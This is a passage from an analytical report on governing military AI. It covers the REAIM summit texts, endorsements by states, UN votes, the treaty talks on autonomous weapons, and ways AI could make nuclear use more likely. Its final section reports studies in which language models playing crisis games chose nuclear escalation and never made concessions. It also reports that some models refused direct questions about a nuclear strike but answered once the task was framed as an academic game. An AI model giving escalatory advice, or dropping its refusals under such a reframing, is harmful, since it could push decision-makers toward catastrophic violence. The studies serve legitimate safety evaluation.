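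The Pathways also omits the sentence on nuclear weapons and puts nothing in its place, but it does not repudiate the sentence. Paragraph 7 builds on the Seoul document, and in paragraph 26 states are asked to make their industries aware of the principles in all three texts. Endorsing the Pathways therefore does not withdraw a state's earlier support for the sentence in the Blueprint, but a state that endorsed only the Pathways has never explicitly accepted it. The paragraph on decision support covers such systems in general, so it would still apply to software that advises a leader in a nuclear crisis.

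The Pathways gives no reason for the omission. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found it unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This explanation fits China's objection in Seoul, but not the fact that three nuclear-armed states had used the wording about themselves in 2022. Perhaps the organisers hoped that a text without the sentence would attract more support, but fewer states endorsed it. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, compared with 63 for the Blueprint, and neither China nor the United States is among the 45.

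RSIS also compared the Pathways with the Global Commission's report and found that the Pathways included only two of the report's five core recommendations, on law and ethics and on national policies. States left out the other three, which called for a binding nuclear commitment, a permanent dialogue and an expert network. Officials from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Britain, Kenya and Singapore had commented on the report before its publication, so the governments closest to REAIM knew of these ideas well before A Coruña. RSIS suspects that the cost of new institutions put states off. The Pathways' paragraphs on audit trails, incident reporting, testing and risk assessment do closely follow the commission's practical advice.

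The table compares the three documents on four themes.

| Theme | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | People remain responsible and accountable for decisions; oversight allows for limits on time and capacity | Responsibility never passes to machines; appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over force | States and individuals answer for actions and omissions; software supports human judgement; no reference to human control |
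| Testing and risk assessment | A need to assess risks; a warning about adoption without enough testing | A commitment to discuss testing, verification and oversight | Risk assessments to "consider" before use and update regularly; testing requirements in purchasing; defined uses |
| Sharing information between states | Exchange of good practices and lessons, to improve understanding of national policies | Encouragement of exchanges, consultations and confidence-building measures | Voluntary sharing of policies and review methods; exercises and visits; crisis communication to "consider" |
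| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | No provision |

Of the three documents, the Pathways goes furthest on sharing information. Its paragraph 23 lists confidence-building measures that states could take to reduce misunderstanding and unintended escalation, including joint table-top exercises, visits to research centres and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All are voluntary, and states need share only what is consistent with national security. None of the documents commits a state to warn another when a military AI system fails. The incident reporting in paragraph 18 of the Pathways is a national measure, so an air force could report a false alarm to its own ministry without telling a neighbouring country why the jets had taken off.

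### Implementation: the criticism and the organisers' answer

Critics complain that the summits produce documents rather than changes in practice. Just Security called the Blueprint "light on how to operationalize" its 20 points. After A Coruña, RSIS argued that a further summit should move beyond outcome documents and develop concrete guardrails for military AI, since states would otherwise pursue strategic advantage unchecked.

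The organisers say they designed the A Coruña summit to address this weakness in the Blueprint. According to Just Security, they had recognised it beforehand and planned to devote the new document to implementation. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that it was time for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps". HCSS (2026), the Hague think tank that serves as the Global Commission's secretariat, said the summit's central question was how to turn principles into operational practice.

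The text partly supports this. The Pathways gives ministry officials a fair amount of practical guidance, while the Call to Action gives very little. Some of the work around the summit was even more practical. In A Coruña, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR also published a report on the 2025 regional consultations, which covered purchasing, incident response and crisis management.

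But hosts have promised implementation before. In his closing remarks in Seoul, the chair said that the focus would now be on "translating principles into concrete actions", according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Spain took up the same task in 2026, and Kenya has adopted it for 2027. The repetition does not prove that the process has failed, because states can reasonably agree on principles first and measures later. The more serious weakness is that none of the three texts requires endorsing states to report which points they have carried out. Without such reports, delegates in Nairobi will have no systematic way to tell whether the Pathways needs more time, better wording or a different approach.

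### The fourth summit: Nairobi, April 2027

The third summit ended without naming a next host. It had been planned for the second half of 2025 but took place later, and RSIS thought that governments had lost some momentum in the meantime. On 19 June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva that Nairobi would host the fourth summit on 7 and 8 April 2027. The Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) describes it as the first REAIM summit in Africa. Kenya had previously co-hosted the Seoul summit and organised African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

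Kenya will have to show what the summits add to the UN's work on the same subject. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General's report and the Geneva exchange of June 2026 have not yet advanced specific areas of consensus among states, whereas REAIM has produced agreed texts. Harjani thinks the summits are better suited than the General Assembly to technical questions, such as how AI affects military decisions and how testing could support regulation. This is a good argument for keeping the summits, though it would be stronger if the agreed texts had attracted growing support.

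Harjani advises Kenya against making another outcome document the main goal. He suggests instead setting up working groups to write guidelines on particular issues, an idea he takes from the stalled Political Declaration. He also suggests a permanent forum for dealing with companies, which are often absent from talks between states, and wider regional consultations to help more governments build expertise. Working groups seem the most promising of these for nuclear risk, because a small group could define "critical" in early warning, which ministers are unlikely to do in a two-day meeting.

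It is not yet clear whether Kenya will follow this advice. Kenya's Ministry of Defence expects discussions on regional capacity, partnerships with private companies and the preparedness of defence institutions. Its announcement does not mention a fourth outcome document or nuclear weapons.

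## Which states have endorsed or refused, and why?

By July 2026, 45 states had endorsed the Pathways to Action from the A Coruña summit. They included three of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom), but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or North Korea. UN resolutions on the same subject have received far more support, with more than 160 votes in favour in both 2024 and 2025, perhaps partly because a yes vote commits a government to less.

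### Endorsements, text by text

| Text | Date | Endorsing states at launch | Latest count | Nuclear-armed states confirmed as endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | 16 February 2023; revised November 2023 | The United States alone in February; 32 on 1 November 2023 | At least 46, March 2024 | United States |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | 16 February 2023 | Around 60 | 58 | China, United States |
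| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Around 60 | 63 | United States |
| Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons | 11 February 2025 | No count found | No count found | France, presumably, as host |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 5 February 2026 | 35, on 5 February 2026 | 45, July 2026 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom |

The last column is complete only for A Coruña, because Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes every name. For the other texts, it may omit some nuclear-armed endorsers. The figure of 46 for the Political Declaration is the number of countries at its March 2024 plenary, excluding observers, and is the latest count found. On 26 February 2026, RSIS reported more than 50 endorsers for The Hague and more than 60 for Seoul, which is consistent with the exact totals of 58 and 63.

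Governments adopted the Paris Declaration at the AI Action Summit, a meeting mostly about civilian AI. The declaration deals with weapons, whereas the REAIM texts cover military AI as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, notes that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI mentions the Paris Declaration alongside the better-known declarations.

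Sources disagree about whether China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters story, says around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the first two summits. RSIS writes that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, and links to the Dutch government's page for it. RSIS is probably right, because the Reuters sentence applies the title of the Seoul document, which China did refuse to endorse, to both summits.

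The number of states endorsing the A Coruña Pathways grew slowly after the summit. When the summit closed on 5 February, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the Spanish list had reached 45 by July, still 18 fewer than the Blueprint had.

Thirty-one of the 45 states that accepted the last summit's text are European, if Turkey, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia are counted as European. Three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), although Kenya will host the next summit.

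### Why fewer states endorsed the A Coruña text

Several people at the summit told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint texts. The Spanish list lends this some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia had all co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI two months before the summit, according to Bruun and colleagues, but none had endorsed the Pathways by July. All five are eastern NATO members with good reason to avoid annoying the United States. That this kept them from endorsing is only an inference, and some may simply have been slow.

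Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, gave a different explanation in the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. She said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. If she is right, the Pathways may have lost endorsers by including some of the practical measures that critics of the Blueprint had asked for.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government might be safer if all of them accepted limits on military AI, but each fears being the only one to do so. That fear explains reluctance about a strict treaty better than reluctance about the Pathways. The Pathways text is worded so weakly that endorsing it would barely restrict a country's armed forces, so governments that refused probably worried about the politics or about where the process might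 lead.

Some observers thought the UN had drawn support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions. This answers the charge that the organisers are rivals, but a foreign ministry with two diplomats working on the subject might still choose the UN and skip the summit.

### The UN votes of 2024, 2025 and 2026

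The General Assembly's First Committee first voted on military AI in autumn 2024, approving a draft resolution by 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The Assembly adopted the draft on 24 December as resolution 79/239. The resolution encouraged states to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

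Only 31 states replied to the request. Bruun and colleagues note that 73 had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier, and suggest that states have less developed positions on military AI in general than on autonomous weapons. Many of the 165 votes may therefore have come from governments that supported discussing military AI before they had formed a position on it.

The committee passed a second text on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record from UN Transcripts. Klare gives 166 votes in favour, but *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings, also gives 163. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December,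 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The committee also voted separately on 14 of the paragraphs, and these votes show more clearly what states disliked. The first operative paragraph drew the most abstentions, 12. India and the United States criticised it for bringing international human rights law into the subject. The paragraph that opened the planned Geneva talks to campaign groups, academics and companies as well as governments drew the most votes against, four.

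South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a third text in autumn 2026. Searches found no published count of that vote, so it is unclear whether opposition has grown since 2025.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

Resolution 80/58 set up informal exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Delegates could discuss norms and next steps but had no mandate to agree on anything. The United States did not attend, according to Klare.

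Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Many speakers warned that AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgement. Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, though some participants raised nuclear command and control. Participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months thinking about what the General Assembly might do next.

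*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, is more hopeful. It argues that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum to replace the present patchwork, though it expects the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. In 2025 the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors were proceeding step by step and did not presume a fixed endpoint. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, resolution 80/58 required it to send the committee a written factual summary of the exchanges.

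### The United States before and after 2025

Until 2025, the United States did more than any other nuclear-armed state to promote declarations on military AI. It wrote the Political Declaration, endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul, and voted for the UN resolution of 2024. The Declaration followed existing Pentagon policy, so it required little change at home.

In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. The delegate also said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and that human rights law was not relevant to the topic.

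The American argument exaggerates what resolution 80/58 does. The resolution convened a three-day discussion, which the UN Secretariat expected to cost about $78,000, and gave nobody power over any country's AI. The argument is more reasonable as a prediction, because the sponsors had left open where the discussion would lead and the Secretary-General had already recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

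The delegate added that the United States welcomed engagement outside the UN. Three months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which states had drafted outside the UN, so hostility to the UN can't be the full explanation. Klare connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten development. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which dismisses "utopian idealism", is consistent with this explanation.

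In the same statement, the American delegate boasted that the US military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. The administration still takes credit for the rules that led to the Political Declaration, while refusing to discuss them at the UN.

### China and Russia

According to Just Security, China refused the Seoul text mainly because of the sentence on nuclear weapons, but searches found no Chinese statement confirming this. Beijing is unlikely to object to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons itself, because Xi Jinping accepted it in his statement with President Biden two months after Seoul. China may have objected to the Seoul sentence because it covers more than that decision, or because it closely follows earlier wording from three Western nuclear powers.

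The nuclear sentence cannot explain what happened in A Coruña, however. The Pathways leaves it out, and China still did not endorse.

At the UN, China has been less negative. It neither opposed nor abstained on the military AI resolutions in 2024 or 2025, although it abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. In the committee's 2024 debate, its delegate objected to export controls, saying they kept advanced technology from developing countries. China also has its own venue, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it launched in October 2023. It may see little benefit in joining a process led by American allies, though this is a guess.

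Russia's delegate told the First Committee in 2025 that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach", based on a concept of "responsible use" that lacked general support. He said that criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not appear in international humanitarian law, and objected that the draft favoured REAIM, which he called non-inclusive. He also said the sponsors exaggerated the risks, arguing that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation.

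The complaint about Western origins has some merit because many of the A Coruña endorsers are European. The claim about errors seems weaker, given the Global Commission's finding on civilian harm.

Russia also wanted to move the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, where it said the talks would cost nothing extra. That body works by consensus, so Russia could block any recommendation there. Russia's delegate warned that the Geneva exchanges might repeat the May 2025 UN consultations on autonomous weapons, where he said a few states had just restated known positions. But Bruun and colleagues report that 96 states took part in those consultations and had active discussions with experts.

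### India and Israel

India has supported the UN process without endorsing the Pathways. It voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two paragraphs about human rights law. According to *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), India abstained because it holds that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and it does not accept obligations under human rights law in that setting. The choice of law can make a large practical difference, since humanitarian law allows a soldier to attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, while human rights law generally permits lethal force only as a last resort.

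In Geneva in June 2026, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that people must remain responsible for the use of force and that human judgement should continue "throughout the AI lifecycle", NDTV reported. But in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, India had asked whether a proposed phrase on human control would leave unclear which phases of a weapon's life it covered. These positions are compatible if India sees the broad principle as politically sound but too vague for an instrument that might become law. Searches found no Indian statement on why it has not endorsed the Pathways.

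Israel did not oppose or abstain on the 2024 resolution on military AI, but it voted against the 2025 one. Its reasons are unclear. Reaching Critical Will records that Israel was one of four states that requested votes on the 2025 text, but does not list it among those that explained their position. On autonomous weapons, Israel moved from abstaining in 2024 to voting against in 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of US administration and rising geopolitical tensions likely contributed to that shift, along with objections to the wording. The same factors may explain Israel's vote on military AI, which changed in the same year as the US vote.

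### Doubts among the states that voted yes

States within the large UN majorities still disagree on some points. Mexico voted for the 2025 text but objected to its repeated use of "responsible", because states had never agreed on what the word means. Its delegate also said the sponsors were treating talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive and resisting clear references to human control. Part of Mexico's criticism closely resembles Russia's, although Mexico wants stronger rules and Russia wants none.

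Egypt asked for firmer language on human control and for the text to give AI's risks priority over its opportunities. It also wanted states to respect international law in every military use of AI. Iran, which abstained, thought it too early to claim that existing law fully applies. Moving the draft towards Egypt's position would have made it less acceptable to Iran, and the sponsors kept the wording vague enough for nearly every state to accept. Neither Mexico nor Egypt has endorsed the Pathways.

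### The treaty track on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its group of experts had the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

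Support grew for a two-tier structure that would prohibit autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 parties that were ready to move towards negotiations on this basis. Other parties replied that existing law was enough.

The General Assembly has repeatedly backed the work by large majorities. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In autumn 2026 the committee approved another, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross described the vote as a call to negotiate an instrument.

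Such majorities have little effect under a consensus rule. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, the Cyprus Mail reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words through the last night.

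UN talks on autonomous weapons finished early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). "Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate a treaty", since the experts could fulfil their mandate by producing a political declaration. It is stronger than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding outcome was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

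Campaigners were angrier. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, told CNA that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the UN framework, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would remove the veto, but the countries that objected in Geneva could stay out.

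### Do declarations draw effort away from a treaty?

Many campaigners think declarations help delay a treaty. Foreign ministries have a limited number of people who understand military AI, and each summit text takes up months of their time. Endorsing a declaration also lets a government tell voters that it is acting on killer robots without accepting any legal limit. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots contrasted the "feeble" Political Declaration with the growing momentum for a treaty. The Secretary-General's 2025 report records a related worry that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive efforts.

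Supporters reply that a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover different things from the political declarations. It would probably not cover early-warning software or decision-support systems, which may well matter more for nuclear risk.

The record of endorsements also counts against the complaint that the declarations draw support away from a treaty. About half of the 42 states in Brazil's statement have endorsed the Pathways, and so have four of the seven that proposed negotiations in 2026. Austria led a working group under the Political Declaration while sponsoring the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. These governments might have pushed even harder for a treaty without the summits, but they clearly did not choose one over the other. Opponents of a treaty have mostly argued that existing law is sufficient, and they could argue this even if no declaration existed.

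The complaint fits the United States best, because it promoted a declaration and has resisted binding rules. After 2025 it largely gave up on declarations, which should have freed time for the treaty talks and removed an excuse for avoiding them. But it voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons after supporting the 2024 one, and a year later it opposed binding rules in Geneva.

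## How could military AI make nuclear use more likely in a crisis?

In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, military AI might produce a false warning, leave leaders less time to decide, steer an uncrewed vehicle too close to nuclear forces, help one state find the missiles another would need to retaliate, or give a leader escalatory advice. Most published experiments are about the advice and how people respond to it. Arguments for the other dangers rely on reasoning about how a crisis might unfold and on a few accidents with conventional weapons.

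### False or misread warning

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are exchanging threats. A satellite detects several heat sources near a missile base, and software classifies them as launches, although they come from a burning fuel depot. The duty officer can see the classification but not the reasons for it, and reports a probable attack. Each level of command shortens the report, so the president hears that an attack has begun. She orders bombers into the air as a precaution. The other side detects the bombers, suspects a first strike and prepares its missiles.

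Software can also misread a launch that really happened, for instance by taking a conventional missile or a space rocket for a nuclear attack.

Machine learning is hard to apply to early warning because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers must train and test the software on missile tests, space launches and simulations, so they can't be sure it would perform as well in a war. Automated air defence systems have made fatal mistakes, even though their crews have had far more practice than early warning crews. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The crews' organisations habitually defaulted to the automated settings.

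As with the drone detector, most of a missile-warning system's alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Assume that a real attack is under way in one of every 100,000 assessments the system makes. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the assessments when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

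(chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of no attack × false-alarm rate)

= (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

The table shows what would happen over ten million assessments, with detection at 99% throughout.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
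|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| Calm: 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| Crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | About 50% |
| Crisis: 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9,900 | 999 | About 91% |

With the original software, about 99 in 100 alarms in calm times are false, so a leader should treat an alarm as a reason to check other sensors. If she retaliated because of the alarm alone, she would almost certainly be starting a war.

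Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises the chance that an alarm is genuine to about 9%. That is a large improvement, but about ten alarms in eleven are still false. No leader could ignore a one-in-eleven chance of attack, yet it is far too weak a basis for firing nuclear missiles. A leader might raise the alert level as a compromise, but a rival could mistake that for preparation to attack.

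In a crisis, about half of the original software's alarms are genuine, even though neither the sensors nor the software has improved. The leader cannot tell whether an alarm is real by checking the same screen again. She needs evidence from a separate source, or nuclear forces that can survive long enough for her to wait.

The estimate of danger before the alarm therefore matters a great deal, and it is a judgement, because there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to calculate it. If intelligence staff, or the software that summarises reports for them, overestimate the danger by a factor of 100, the staff will think an alarm that is 99% likely to be false has about a 50% chance of being real.

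Independent confirmation helps more than a modest improvement in one system. Suppose that in calm times satellites and radar each have the original error rates and fail for unrelated reasons. When both raise an alarm, the alarm is genuine about 91% of the time. But if one AI program merges the two data streams and misreads both because of a single error, the second sensor adds almost no evidence, and the figure could stay close to 1%.

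Officers may also become less sceptical as false alarms become rarer. People made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

### Less time to decide

AI can shorten the time armed forces need to find targets and plan strikes, so a conventional war near nuclear forces could change much more within an hour than it would without AI. AI does not change the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which is about half an hour.

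AI has begun to reduce the staff and time needed for conventional operations. Kahn and colleagues write that a US Army corps using Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 air strikes on Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

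A government facing such an enemy might fear losing its radars and command posts before its leaders had agreed on what was happening. It could respond by automating its own assessments, consulting fewer people or preparing orders in advance. Its enemy would probably notice some of this and hurry too. Leaders on both sides would then have less time to discover that an alarm was false.

Having fewer people involved may also increase the risk. Among 2,000 staff, somebody may know that a suspicious-looking convoy leaves its base for the same exercise every spring, while 20 people supervising software are less likely to know this. But a small team may avoid some of the confusion of a large one.

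States could keep slow procedures for nuclear decisions while using fast software for conventional targeting. This would be sensible but hard to maintain in a war. A leader who wants an hour to think may feel unable to take it if the enemy is destroying another radar every ten minutes.

### An autonomous vehicle near nuclear forces

In a hypothetical case, a navy uses uncrewed boats to follow foreign submarines. Jamming cuts one boat's radio link while it is following a submarine that carries nuclear missiles and is heading for its patrol area. The boat's software continues the pursuit, as its designers intended. The rival's admirals conclude that the other side has started hunting their nuclear forces, and they sink the boat. The first navy knows only that its boat has vanished, and sends warships to find out why.

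No officer in this example decided to threaten a nuclear force. The government could truthfully explain that the boat had lost contact, but the rival would have little reason to believe it, because the government would probably say the same if the pursuit had been deliberate. A human crew could blunder into the same situation, but a captain who saw how the other side was reacting could turn back. The software will turn back only if its designers foresaw the case, and a boat tested in open water may have no rule for the approaches to a submarine base. The Political Declaration's measures on defined uses and testing should catch this gap if a ministry applies them to each area where the boat will patrol.

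An incident with an uncrewed boat may also be easier to contain, because there is no crew to rescue or avenge and both governments might let the matter drop. But the lower risk of escalation could encourage a navy to send such boats to places where it would never risk a crew. The net effect on nuclear risk is unclear and probably depends on where the boats patrol.

### Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles

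Nuclear-armed states put missiles on submarines and trucks so that some would survive a surprise attack. A leader who is confident of this can wait when an alarm seems doubtful. AI could weaken that confidence by searching satellite images, radar data and sonar recordings for these missiles much faster than human analysts can.

Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and its rival can usually locate a tenth of them. About 36 would survive a strike. If better software let the rival locate nine-tenths, only about four would survive, and the country might worry that missile defences could stop their missiles. In a crisis, its leader would have reasons to send the launchers out of their bases early, to fire on warning of an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion, or to let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. The leader would find it much harder to wait out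 even an alarm that had a 50% chance of being false. Firing on warning and delegating authority both increase the danger of a mistaken launch, and moving the launchers early could alarm the rival.

A frightened government might also automate its retaliation. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This gives a weak state a motive to reduce human control, the opposite of what most declarations call for.

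This can happen even if the rival is not planning an attack and its software does not work well. The state that fears being tracked cannot inspect the program, so it has to guess, and military planners have good reasons to assume the worst.

An attack would still be extremely risky. If the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances were independent, it would destroy all 40 only about 1.5% of the time. Even at 99%, at least one would survive in about a third of attempts. Locating a truck is also easier than hitting it, because it can drive away while the missile is in flight. These odds should discourage a sensible attacker, but Britain can take less comfort from them because it relies entirely on submarines and may have only one on patrol.

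### Escalatory advice and the simulated crises of 2026

Suppose a rival's army is advancing and a staff officer asks a language model what the government could do. The model lists five options, including a nuclear threat. The officer has ten minutes, so he copies the list into the leader's briefing. The leader might never have considered a nuclear threat, but it now looks like a standard option that her staff has examined. She makes the threat, and the rival replies with one of its own.

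Payne, of King's College London, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash would behave as leaders of two opposing nuclear powers, which were fictional but loosely inspired by the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

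Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. After any nuclear move, even a signal, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess at the motive.

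Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, a ministry that tested this model only in exercises without deadlines might have wrongly concluded that it was cautious.

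Payne's scoring rules probably explain part of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won outright. Two games ended at the deadline with a winning nuclear strike. Payne suggests that the models' training or a concern with reputation may explain the lack of concessions. A simpler explanation is that concessions would have cost territory, which the models could have learned from earlier turns. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

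*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios with real states as the decision-makers, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered each multiple-choice question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

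The two results differ less than they appear to, because Payne counted games in which either side ever used a nuclear weapon, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and the decisions were independent, nearly half of games that long would include it. Payne's scoring rules and the direct competition between models may explain much of the remaining difference.

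For a decision-support system, inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem than the average level of escalation. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model's five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once and got a nuclear threat would not know that a second attempt might have left it out. Consistent models are not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

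The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use also varied with the country in the leading role. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. If American planners used one of these models to play North Korea in an exercise, they could end up expecting a nuclear threat that the real government would not make. Jensen and colleagues stress that some of these differences may correctly reflect national doctrines, and their design cannot distinguish accuracy from bias. They also had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options left out steps that a real leader might take first, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

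Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power, in several languages, on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already certain to win. GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended it in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and every run in French or Portuguese.

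These launch rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, because Touchent deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the instructions and made launching the surest way to win. The effect of language is more useful to know, since an army may buy a model after testing in English and then use it in French. Touchent also found that several models refused direct questions about a nuclear strike but answered when the task was presented as a move in an academic game, so a ministry should not rely on such refusals as a safeguard.

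### The earlier wargames of 2024

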